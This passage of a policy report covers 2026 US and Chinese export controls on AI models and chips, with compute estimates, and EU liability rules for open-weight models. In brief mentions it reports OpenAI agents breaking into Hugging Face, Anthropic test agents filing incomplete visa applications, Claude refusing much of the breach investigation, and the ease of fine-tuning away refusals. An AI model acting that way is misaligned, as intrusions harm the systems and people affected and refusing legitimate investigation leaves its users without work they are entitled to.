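Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic's own foreign employees were also exempt, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. The letter said that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter did not explain this phrase. Lutnick also kept the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

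On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In his statement, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

Anthropic made one technical change during those 18 days. It trained a new filter that blocks the method in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases, although the filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company also listed several commitments, some of which continued earlier work:

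- to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release;
- to report serious ways around the safeguards quickly;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to help write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

These commitments fit an executive order of 2 June, which told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share new models before release. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House that developers now know his bureau can restrict their models if they stay outside the scheme. A company deciding whether to take part must therefore consider that refusing could bring a letter like the one Anthropic received.

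### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

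Neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns listed countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Russian officer. The House members also asked whether Commerce had carried out the agency consultation and public notice that the 2018 law requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler replied to a similar question in July that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same review by other departments as a licence application.

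A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable 5 user sends questions and gets answers but never receives the weights. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies have relied on to treat remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. It adds that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

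Commerce could answer that hosted access lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled person can recover something like the source code from a finished program, but the regulations still don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as a deemed export. Distillation is a good reason for Congress to consider a new law, but a weaker reason to read the existing one so broadly, because almost any capable hosted model can be distilled.

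The order had a firmer basis when applied to Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. Harvard Law Review's suggestion that Anthropic could use the exclusion for published material looks doubtful because, although anyone in a supported country could buy access to Fable 5, customers could not pass the model on to others.

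Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether hosted access is an export.

### Did the order drive users to open models?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, one day after the letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release the market's reply and say that Z.ai advertised the model as free of borders, since any business could download it and run it on its own machines. But a model of that size takes more than a day to train and test, so Z.ai could not have built it in response to the order. The order could have affected only when Z.ai announced the model and how the company described it.

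Other companies also saw a chance to sell products that would make customers less dependent on the US government. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers abroad to use open-weight models to keep control of their systems. These statements are good evidence of what sellers thought customers feared, but they don't establish that customers switched.

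Use of Chinese models grew a great deal in 2026. On OpenRouter they had 6 to 13 percent of all tokens in February and at least half in one week of October. But that period included the launch of Kimi K3, free offers from MiniMax and several cheap DeepSeek updates, each of which could have attracted customers without any action by the Commerce Department. The share of about 61 percent that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite is a single figure for the leading models in 2026, so it can't show a change in June. The South Korean study of new models can't show one either, because it combines January to August into one total.

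A proper test would follow the same customers week by week before 12 June, during the 18 days and after 1 July. The immediate effect was probably small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and those that had could return to another Claude model. Researchers would also learn little about lasting change from a firm that switched to GLM-5.2 for two weeks and then went back.

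The order may have had more influence on long-term plans. A bank or ministry choosing a system for the next five years has now seen the US government cut off foreign users on a Friday evening without warning. It might choose open weights as insurance even if it never used Fable 5, and that choice could take a year or more to appear in usage figures.

### Why chips still matter after release

Once a model's weights are public, chips still limit who can train its successor. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H200 for numbers stored in 16 bits. A developer with 10,000 of them would need the following time for one training run:

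| Training run | Operations | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Epoch's estimate) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 17 days |
| GPT-5 (Epoch's speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 191 days |
| The threshold in ECCN 4E091 | 10²⁶ | 289 days |

These times exclude failed runs and experiments, which also use chips. A developer that needs six months for each large run can try far fewer ideas than a competitor that needs three weeks.

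Chips also limit how many agents a country can run. Take the same 10,000 chips, and suppose that each produces 1,000 tokens a second and that a working agent needs 50:

10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 200,000 agents

A country with 100,000 such chips could run two million agents on the same published model. The actual number depends on the model and the work. Agents often wait for tools to finish, which lets a chip serve more of them, but it can serve fewer when they read long records. At the same rate, the 140 trillion tokens that China used each day in March 2026 would occupy about 1.6 million chips. This estimate is probably too high, because the total likely includes text that models read, which chips process faster than text that models write.

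Governments can also control chips more easily than files, because someone has to manufacture, ship and power them. US rules score a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. The January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export chips scoring 4,800 or more to any country, although it exempted many buyers. The H200 scores about 15,800. The older controls on China don't depend on that rule. BIS extended them in 2023 to more countries and to the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China, and in December 2024 it added the fast memory that AI chips need.

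### Rented chips and the shift to Huawei

A company can avoid controls on chip shipments by renting chips abroad. A Chinese developer can train a model over the internet on computers in Malaysia and then download the weights, without any chips entering China.

The January 2025 rule was meant to close this gap in two ways. Foreign companies that used its main exception to buy chips would have had to promise not to rent customers from outside the favoured countries enough computing power to train a controlled model. BIS would also have presumed that certain cloud services for Chinese AI developers led to an illegal export of the finished model's weights, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. The article concludes that the gap appeared to reopen when Commerce abandoned the rule.

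The Remote Access Security Act is aimed at the same gap. It would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items, including chips, but as of the end of June 2026 it was still a bill. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick assumed a similar power over models without waiting for Congress.

Chinese developers found it harder to rent computing in Asia during 2026, and by autumn they had lost some of the chips they used there. A reported delay at Z.ai is consistent with a shortage, but one company's delay is weak evidence because training runs can fall behind for many reasons. If the loss lasts, it should affect the next generation of Chinese models more than the ones people have already downloaded.

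Chinese developers have also been moving to Huawei chips, partly because their government wants them to. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that after Washington approved limited sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips they could get. Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese manufacturers. Some of the current shortage is therefore a result of China's choice rather than US controls.

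The United States has also tried to make Huawei's chips risky to use. When BIS abandoned the January 2025 rule, it issued guidance warning companies that it presumes Huawei's Ascend 910 chips fall under General Prohibition 10, which bars dealing in goods involved in a breach of the export rules. A data centre in Malaysia that installs these chips could therefore face US penalties even if it buys nothing from an American company. The warning is less of a deterrent to Chinese firms that have already lost access to American chips.

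### Did chip controls slow Chinese developers or help them?

People who think the controls worked can point to the difference in resources. Epoch's estimates suggest that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot also ran short of computing capacity when it launched K3. A company with a popular product would normally buy more chips, and US controls made that harder. The higher estimates of the lag from autumn 2026 also fit this view, though closed developers were making distillation harder at the same time.

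Graylin and Rosenwasser argue instead that the gap between the US and China narrowed during three years of tighter controls, and that the chip shortage may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheap, efficient models and give them away. K3 is a good example of such a model, since it uses under 4 percent of its weights for each token.

The gap between US and Chinese models is much smaller than it was when GPT-4 came out in 2023, but Epoch's estimates of the average lag show no further narrowing in early 2026. The estimates also don't show how far Chinese developers would have got with as many chips as they wanted, which is the most important comparison.

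Chinese developers would probably have done no worse without the controls. A developer with plenty of chips can use every efficient method that a developer with few chips can, and it can also run more experiments. American companies also have reason to look for efficient methods because they want cheaper models, though a shortage might force engineers to find some they would otherwise have missed. The controls therefore probably slowed Chinese developers, although by an unknown amount. Gaps in enforcement and access to rented chips would have reduced the effect.

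The claim that controls made Chinese models more open is more plausible. A company with too few chips to serve all its customers loses less by publishing its weights, because other companies can then use their own chips to serve the customers it can't. But companies also publish weights when they have no shortage. Meta published Llama 2 in 2023, when it was free to buy all the American chips it could afford, and a new company may publish its weights to become known. Chinese developers could therefore have published theirs without the controls.

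Open release can also weaken the effect of chip controls. Once Moonshot published K3's weights, other companies could serve the customers that Moonshot had no capacity for. American companies can offer K3 on Nvidia's best chips, which Moonshot can't freely buy.

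## China's proposed controls on exporting models and agents

US rules do not restrict published weights, but China has proposed rules that may require developers to get a licence before publishing some models. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which would add 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine.

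Companies may not export the catalogue's prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export its restricted ones. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, writes that recent additions have mostly covered industries where China dominates world production, such as rare earths and magnets. The ministries also added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

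### The draft list and the duty already in force

The 23 AI entries are still proposals. Six would ban exports and 17 would require a licence. The ministries took comments until 15 November. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer dated 3 December, still calls the list a consultation draft. This suggests that no final list had appeared by then, but the article also describes the comment period as still open, so it may have been written earlier.

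A separate duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until the final list replaces it. Anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register with the commerce ministry online, even if the export had already begun. Companies have to register in four situations:

- they transfer ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- they license technology in China for use abroad;
- technology in China comes under foreign ownership or control;
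- the ministry tells them to register for some other reason.

The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) describes the purpose of registration, which is different from licensing, as finding out what companies are exporting and guarding against risks. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty, and thinks the government is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

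### Three tests for large models

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model. This includes the weights, important copies saved during training, the source code, the design, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
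3. Its capability is "global leading", which means that it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

The first figure is the same as in the January 2025 US rule on closed models. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so no Chinese model released as of 20 October would have reached that figure. Four Chinese models met the second test: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

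A model can meet the second test and be far below the first. Engineers estimate the operations used in training with this formula:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, on 40 trillion tokens:

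6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This is only 12 percent of the 10²⁶-operation threshold, but the model exceeds the parameter threshold by 25 percent. With the same design, the developer would need to train on about 333 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The parameter test suits Chinese developers' current models better because many of these models use only a small part of their weights at a time to save computing.

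However, developers could avoid the second test by limiting a model to 1.9 trillion parameters. As of October, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai had not passed 2 trillion, although ChinaTalk expects their next models to exceed that. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The third test is the hardest to predict. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and the ranking can come from a Chinese or foreign testing organisation or from a large industrial platform. It can measure overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. A fairly small model could meet this test just by being popular, as DeepSeek's Flash model was when it topped OpenRouter's usage ranking in October. A model's rank can also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on one index in about two months, and a smaller model in ninth place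 would have needed no licence if it had fallen two more places.

### Limits based on training data

Two further entries depend on a model's training data. The draft would ban exports of models that a company offers as a service after training them on China's "core data", its most sensitive category. Models trained on "important data" would need an export licence. The Straits Times says the Chinese internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

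The same article describes the 2-trillion-parameter test as applying to models trained on important data, so the test would not cover a model trained only on ordinary web pages. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the data entry and the three tests as separate grounds for control, as does the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Their reading is more likely to be right, since both firms go through the draft entry by entry.

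The important-data entry would not cover a model if the data is lawfully available to the public. It also would not cover a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the data used, the model doesn't reproduce the important data, the developer takes security measures, and the important data doesn't substantially improve research on core technology in its field. If officials measure the share in tokens, the limit for a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would be 40 billion. A model outside this entry would still be controlled if it met one of the three tests.

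### Agents, malicious code and software flaws

| Subject | Export banned | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models offered as services after training on core data | Models offered as services after training on important data |
| Large models | No general ban | Core technology of models that meet one of the three tests |
| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Technology for planning tasks, coordinating agents, using tools or making strategic decisions, above set thresholds |
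| Hacking | AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, above set thresholds and able to attack the same sensitive systems | AI that helps people find software flaws, above set benchmarks |
| Computing | No ban | Some chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

The proposed ban on exporting agents depends on what an agent is built for. It would probably cover an agent built to run a power grid, but not a general office assistant that a ministry happens to use. In March, Chinese authorities had reportedly told state offices to keep OpenClaw off their computers. This entry would ban the export of agents made for the most sensitive of those offices.

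Agents for ordinary work would need a licence only above certain thresholds. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, these would be based on how deeply an agent can carry out a task, its accuracy, its success rate and its ability to operate computer systems. The firm's summary and Akin's both omit the figures, so a company can't tell from them whether its agent would need a licence.

A success rate is also an awkward way to classify a framework, because it depends on the model and the test. For example, Zheng and colleagues got very different scores from OpenClaw with the same model, depending on how they connected it to the test. An exporter could stay under the threshold by testing its framework with a weak model, and the customer could then switch to a better one by changing a few settings. The final rules will need to specify which model to use in the test.

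Frameworks often have contributors from several countries, but under the draft the ministry mostly doesn't need to decide a framework's nationality. It looks at whether controlled technology leaves China. OpenClaw's code is already public, so it falls outside the controls. If Tencent has added private improvements to its version that pass the thresholds, it would need a licence to send them abroad.

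The entry on finding software flaws requires a licence instead of banning exports, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that defenders use this technology as well as attackers. A capable general model could fall under both hacking entries, since it may be able to find a flaw and write code to exploit it. The firm advises companies to consider what a product can do and what they designed it for, not just its name. On that basis, a model such as Kimi K3 seems more likely to need a licence than to be banned from export, but the ministries have not given examples.

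### One model, four routes abroad

The model with 2.5 trillion parameters could reach users in Kenya in four ways. The commerce ministry explained how it would treat most of them in a Q&A published with the announcement. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the Q&A in full. The following assumes that the final rules match the draft.

With **hosted access**, the developer keeps the model in China and sells access through an app or API. This needs no technology export licence, because customers receive answers but not the weights. A developer that also sent customers model files or controlled technical documents could still need a licence for those. The US order on Anthropic's models in June, by contrast, restricted hosted access itself.

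If a bank in Nairobi wants to license a Chinese model's weights and run the model on its own machines, the developer needs an export licence, even if it keeps all the intellectual property. Under the existing procedure, the developer must ask the local commerce authorities for permission before serious negotiations begin, and they have 30 business days to decide. After signing a contract, the developer applies for the licence, which can take another 15 business days. Official review can therefore take nine weeks, plus the time spent negotiating. The same process would presumably apply if an American cloud company wanted to offer a model whose weights were still private.

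**The developer's own foreign servers.** The developer copies the weights to a data centre it owns in Malaysia so that customers in Africa get faster answers. This still counts as an export, even though no other company receives the weights. The ministry promises easier treatment for such transfers, including automatic licences, because it considers the risk "relatively controllable". The bank in Nairobi could then buy hosted access from the Malaysian data centre without its own licence.

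In an open release, the developer uploads the weights to Hugging Face for anyone to download. The ministry lists open-sourcing among the activities that would get automatic licences, which should let an export go ahead almost as soon as the developer reports it. Once the weights are public, the controls no longer apply to them. The freight company in Nairobi can therefore keep using Kimi K3 whatever the final rules require of new models.

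The ministry would also exempt lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device. It has not said how much a developer must shrink a model for it to count as lightweight. A model compressed to run on phones seems to qualify, but one that needs an expensive workstation may not.

### Why the first open release remains uncertain

The exclusion for public technology covers models already in the public domain. A new model is private until its developer uploads it, so the upload itself seems to need an automatic licence. US rules don't require this step.

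The ordinary Chinese procedure wouldn't work for an open release because it starts with a planned negotiation and ends with a signed contract. Someone who publishes a model has no particular foreign buyer and may never learn who downloaded it. Open developers would therefore depend on the automatic licence, but the ministries have not published its full details. Akin writes only that such measures "may be available". Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the promise as an exemption before the final rules appear.

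The effect of an automatic licence also depends on whether officials could refuse or delay it. If they could, every large open release from China would depend on their approval; otherwise, the licence would be little more than a notice to the government. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after launching the hosted version, so even a short review could have disrupted that schedule.

Automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, while the public-domain exclusion applies to banned ones too. A developer could not get a licence to publish a banned tool for writing malicious code. But if someone published it anyway, these export controls would no longer cover the copies, although other Chinese laws might. A model with fewer than 2 trillion parameters may have no rank on the day of release because outsiders haven't tested it yet, so its developer may not know whether it needs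 a licence.

For now, companies only have to register. Publishing a model under an open licence probably counts as one of the four situations, because the licence gives people abroad permission to use technology from China. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open release. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters, so it may have registered because of the ranking test or as a precaution.

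In November, Moonshot released the full weights of a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (21 November 2026) reports the release and calls the model the world's largest open one. Kimi K3 already had 2.8 trillion parameters, so K3.1 Pro must be well above the second threshold. The article doesn't mention whether Moonshot registered first. The release is good evidence that the government was still willing to allow the release of very large models during the interim period, but it can't show how officials will use a licensing power they don't yet have.

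### Manus and the sale of AI companies

A foreign company can also acquire Chinese technology by buying the firm that owns it. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. China's commerce ministry reviewed the purchase. A security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, then resulted in the deal's reversal.

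ChinaTalk argues that the registration duty for changes of ownership turns the Manus case into a general rule, so that similar deals would now need an export licence and moving a company's legal home abroad would not avoid the requirement. This goes slightly further than the current rules, which require the owner of a company like Manus to register. The owner would need a licence only if the final list covered the company's technology. The rules might still not apply to a founder who left China before building anything valuable.

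Chinese officials have reason to worry about companies leaving. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* says that US limits on investment in Chinese AI have led some American funds to demand that companies they have invested in leave China entirely. It cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. Such a move can take unpublished code, training methods and experienced staff out of the country.

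### Which changes did the draft cause?

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered because Announcement No. 48 required them to. The causes of other changes in autumn 2026 are less clear. The commerce ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, and those talks reportedly took place over the summer. Companies could have started preparing for the rules before 16 October, so the order of events is less useful as evidence of what caused those changes.

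Alibaba reportedly issued a flagship Qwen model without its weights. The draft may have made that decision easier, since hosted access would need no licence, but Alibaba could well have made it anyway. It had already kept Qwen 3.6 Plus as a hosted model earlier in the year, and its large cloud business earns money when customers can't get a model elsewhere.

Tencent and Moonshot reportedly reduced the hacking ability of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing them. A model that is worse at finding software flaws might stay below the draft's benchmark for that skill, but K3.1 Pro would still need a licence because of its size. Developers also had other reasons for caution, such as the British and American warning about Kimi K3 and the ARTEX attacks, and Z.ai had already delayed GLM-5.3's weights in August. The draft was probably one influence among several. If the ministries drop the entry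 on software flaws and developers still remove attack skills, that would suggest the draft was a minor influence.

The draft may also have led some companies to release models sooner. ChinaTalk noted that companies had an incentive to publish large models before the licence requirement took effect, because it would exclude models that were already public. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro during this period, in November, but a single release is weak evidence of a rush because Chinese developers had been releasing models frequently all year.

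### Protecting technology, preventing misuse or gaining leverage

The commerce ministry says the AI entries are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control while encouraging open source. The ban on malicious-code technology fits this aim well. China was also discussing AI safety with the United States when it published the draft, as KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports.

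Safety is a less convincing explanation for the tests for large models. Under the third test, a model could need a licence because it ranks among the ten safest in the world. The ministry promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, even though an outdated hacking tool can still do damage. Automatic licences for open release would also do little for safety unless officials test the models first. Officials could still argue that size and rank are reasonable warnings because the most advanced models are usually the most dangerous.

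These features make more sense if the aim is to protect China's lead in valuable technology. ChinaTalk attributes the entries on large models, chips and computing clusters mainly to this aim, and those on hacking and training data mainly to state security. Agents fall somewhere between the two. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology interpreted an earlier revision similarly. Its *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) described new entries on battery manufacturing as a sign of China's confidence that it led the world in those technologies.

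The draft promises automatic licences for giving away a model's weights, which a government trying to protect those weights would hardly do. But weights alone don't let others build a successor. The draft could therefore let Chinese developers keep winning users with free models while making it harder for foreign companies to buy the knowledge needed to build the next ones. That aim probably best explains the entries on large models and the rule on foreign ownership, while safety better explains the ban on malicious code.

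Some commentators see the draft mainly as a source of bargaining power. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary from Hong Kong's HK01, argues that China has built up leverage to match US restrictions on chips. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the draft was "more than routine maintenance" and that China would not stand still just because relations with the West were steadier. The ministry denies that the draft is aimed at any country.

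The draft's weakness as a bargaining tool is that China can't take back weights that people abroad have already downloaded. It could threaten to withhold only future models and unpublished technology. A ban on new releases could also send users to American open models. Critics of the June order feared that the US would send users to Chinese models in the same way. The threat would work best against companies that want to buy a Chinese start-up or license a model whose weights are still private.

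The government also has a strong interest in keeping Chinese models open. The People's Daily article, which appeared six days after comments closed, praises open models for giving developing countries advanced AI at low cost. The commerce ministry promises extra help with technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so it could also use licences to favour friendly countries. Automatic licences would let Beijing keep encouraging open release while giving it a legal basis to intervene when a particular model worries officials or a trade dispute worsens.

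## Who can be held responsible when developer, host and user are in different countries

A licensing system like the one China has proposed gives a government a say before a model leaves the country. If an agent built on published weights later does damage, the victim has to look for someone to hold responsible. Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's task force on AI, said of AI that breaks into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he was discussing recent incidents, including one in which Anthropic's test agents sent incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic had trained the model and was running it, so the product was clearly Anthropic's. But an agent that runs on open weights can involve six parties in several countries, and most of those parties can't see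 what the agent does.

### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | Law most likely to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing, once others run the weights | Its own hosted service and its future releases | Law of its home country; the EU AI Act if it offers the model there |
| Model repository | Uploads, accounts and downloads | New downloads from its own site | Law of its home country; EU rules on hosting illegal content |
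| Cloud host | The renter's identity, payments and network traffic | The rented machines | Law where the host and its data centres are |
| Company that fine-tunes | Its own training data and tests | Distribution of its own version | Law of its home country; the EU AI Act in some cases |
| Framework maintainer | Bug reports and some update checks | New downloads and updates | Very little |
| Deployer | Everything the agent does, if it keeps records | The agent, immediately | Law where it is based, and often where the harm occurs |

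A cloud host that sells access to the model sees every request. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, notes that such hosts may also offer contractual protections and established security controls. A customer that rents only the machines and loads the weights itself usually gets neither for the model and has to keep its own records.

One company can also have several roles. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents when Claude refused to do much of the analysis. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how the investigators turned instead to a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed. Z.ai had trained the model in China, Nvidia had altered it in the United States, and Hugging Face was the deployer as well as a repository. If the model had made a serious mistake,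 Z.ai could have blamed the compression and Nvidia the original training, and only Hugging Face would have had a record of what happened.

### Which duties the EU's open-source exemption lifts

The EU's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models", which include large language models. They apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, posting weights on a public repository counts as offering the model. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, has four basic duties:

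- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The open-source exemption lifts the first two obligations. It also excuses a developer outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The reasoning is that an open developer already publishes much of this information, since the exemption requires it to release the weights and describe the model's design and use. The obligations on copyright and training data still apply, because the weights reveal little about either.

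To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, change and pass on the model. The guidelines rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for some purposes. DeepSeek's R1 should qualify because it is released under the MIT licence. Kimi K3 probably does not, because larger businesses that sell access to it must first sign an agreement with Moonshot.

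The exemption ends altogether for a model with "systemic risk", meaning one capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise and the Commission can also designate smaller models. K3 has probably passed this threshold too. Epoch put Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token to K2.5's 32 billion. If Moonshot trained both on the same amount of text:

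5.8 × 10²⁴ × 104 ÷ 32 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵

The developer of such a model must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights doesn't fulfil any of these duties, so the reason for the exemption no longer applies. But the duties are hard to apply to open models. Protecting weights from theft has little point once they are public, and Moonshot can't track incidents on machines it can't see. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identifies significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice cover this type of release.

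### When a company that changes a model becomes its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the new version if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computation. Its duties then cover only the changes it made. For K3, a third would be about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A European company that trains K3 on a billion tokens of its own text would use:

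6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁰

That is about a ten-thousandth of the limit. Almost nobody who adapts a large model will reach it, which spares small companies a lot of paperwork. Computation is a reasonable guide to how much new ability a company has added, but a poor guide to how much protection it has removed, because removing a model's refusals can take even less computation. Someone who posts a dangerous version would therefore also stay far below the limit.

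A company can take on duties in two other ways. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider, and might have to document training it knows nothing about. A business that sells a chatbot or an agent under its own name is also the provider of an AI system, and separate rules apply to that role. Most of these rules are light unless the system does something the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

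### What the Commission can do about a developer in Beijing

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Graylin and Rosenwasser give the Act's maximum fine as 7 percent or 35 million euros, but that maximum applies to banned uses of AI. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

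If the Commission wanted to act against Moonshot over K3, it could download and test the model without asking anyone, which it can't do with a closed model. It would request documents from Moonshot's representative in the EU. If K3 has lost the exemption, failing to have a representative is itself a breach. But a Chinese court is very unlikely to enforce a European fine, so the Commission would depend on Moonshot having assets or customers in the EU that it wanted to keep. A developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe could ignore the fine.

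The Commission would have more influence over companies against which it can enforce its decisions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that knowingly leaves illegal material online can lose its protection from liability, so Hugging Face would probably take down a model the Commission had ordered off the market. European cloud companies would also have good reason to stop selling access to it.

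### Agent frameworks and compensation in EU law

The Act has no category for an agent framework without a model. It regulates models and "AI systems", which it defines by their ability to infer from their inputs how to produce an output. OpenClaw can't do this until someone connects a model to it, so on its own it is probably neither a model nor an AI system. The combination is an AI system, and its provider is the company that sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Tencent would therefore have duties if it sold an agent in the EU with a model built in, while the foundation that maintains OpenClaw's code would have none for the framework alone.

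Under the Act, companies that supply components for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to help its maker comply, but maintainers who publish tools under a free licence are exempt. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, suits frameworks better. It gives organisations that support open-source software for commercial use some light duties, such as having a security policy and reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting, but regulators can't fine these organisations. It applies in full from December 2027.

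None of these rules entitles a victim to compensation. The EU dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It makes manufacturers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of carelessness. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the whole product. An injured person in Lyon could therefore sue the company that sold the agent without finding the volunteer who wrote part of the framework. It is less clear whether a company like Moonshot acts commercially when it gives weights away, since the release also attracts paying customers to its hosted service.

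### The US review and its missing rule on open models

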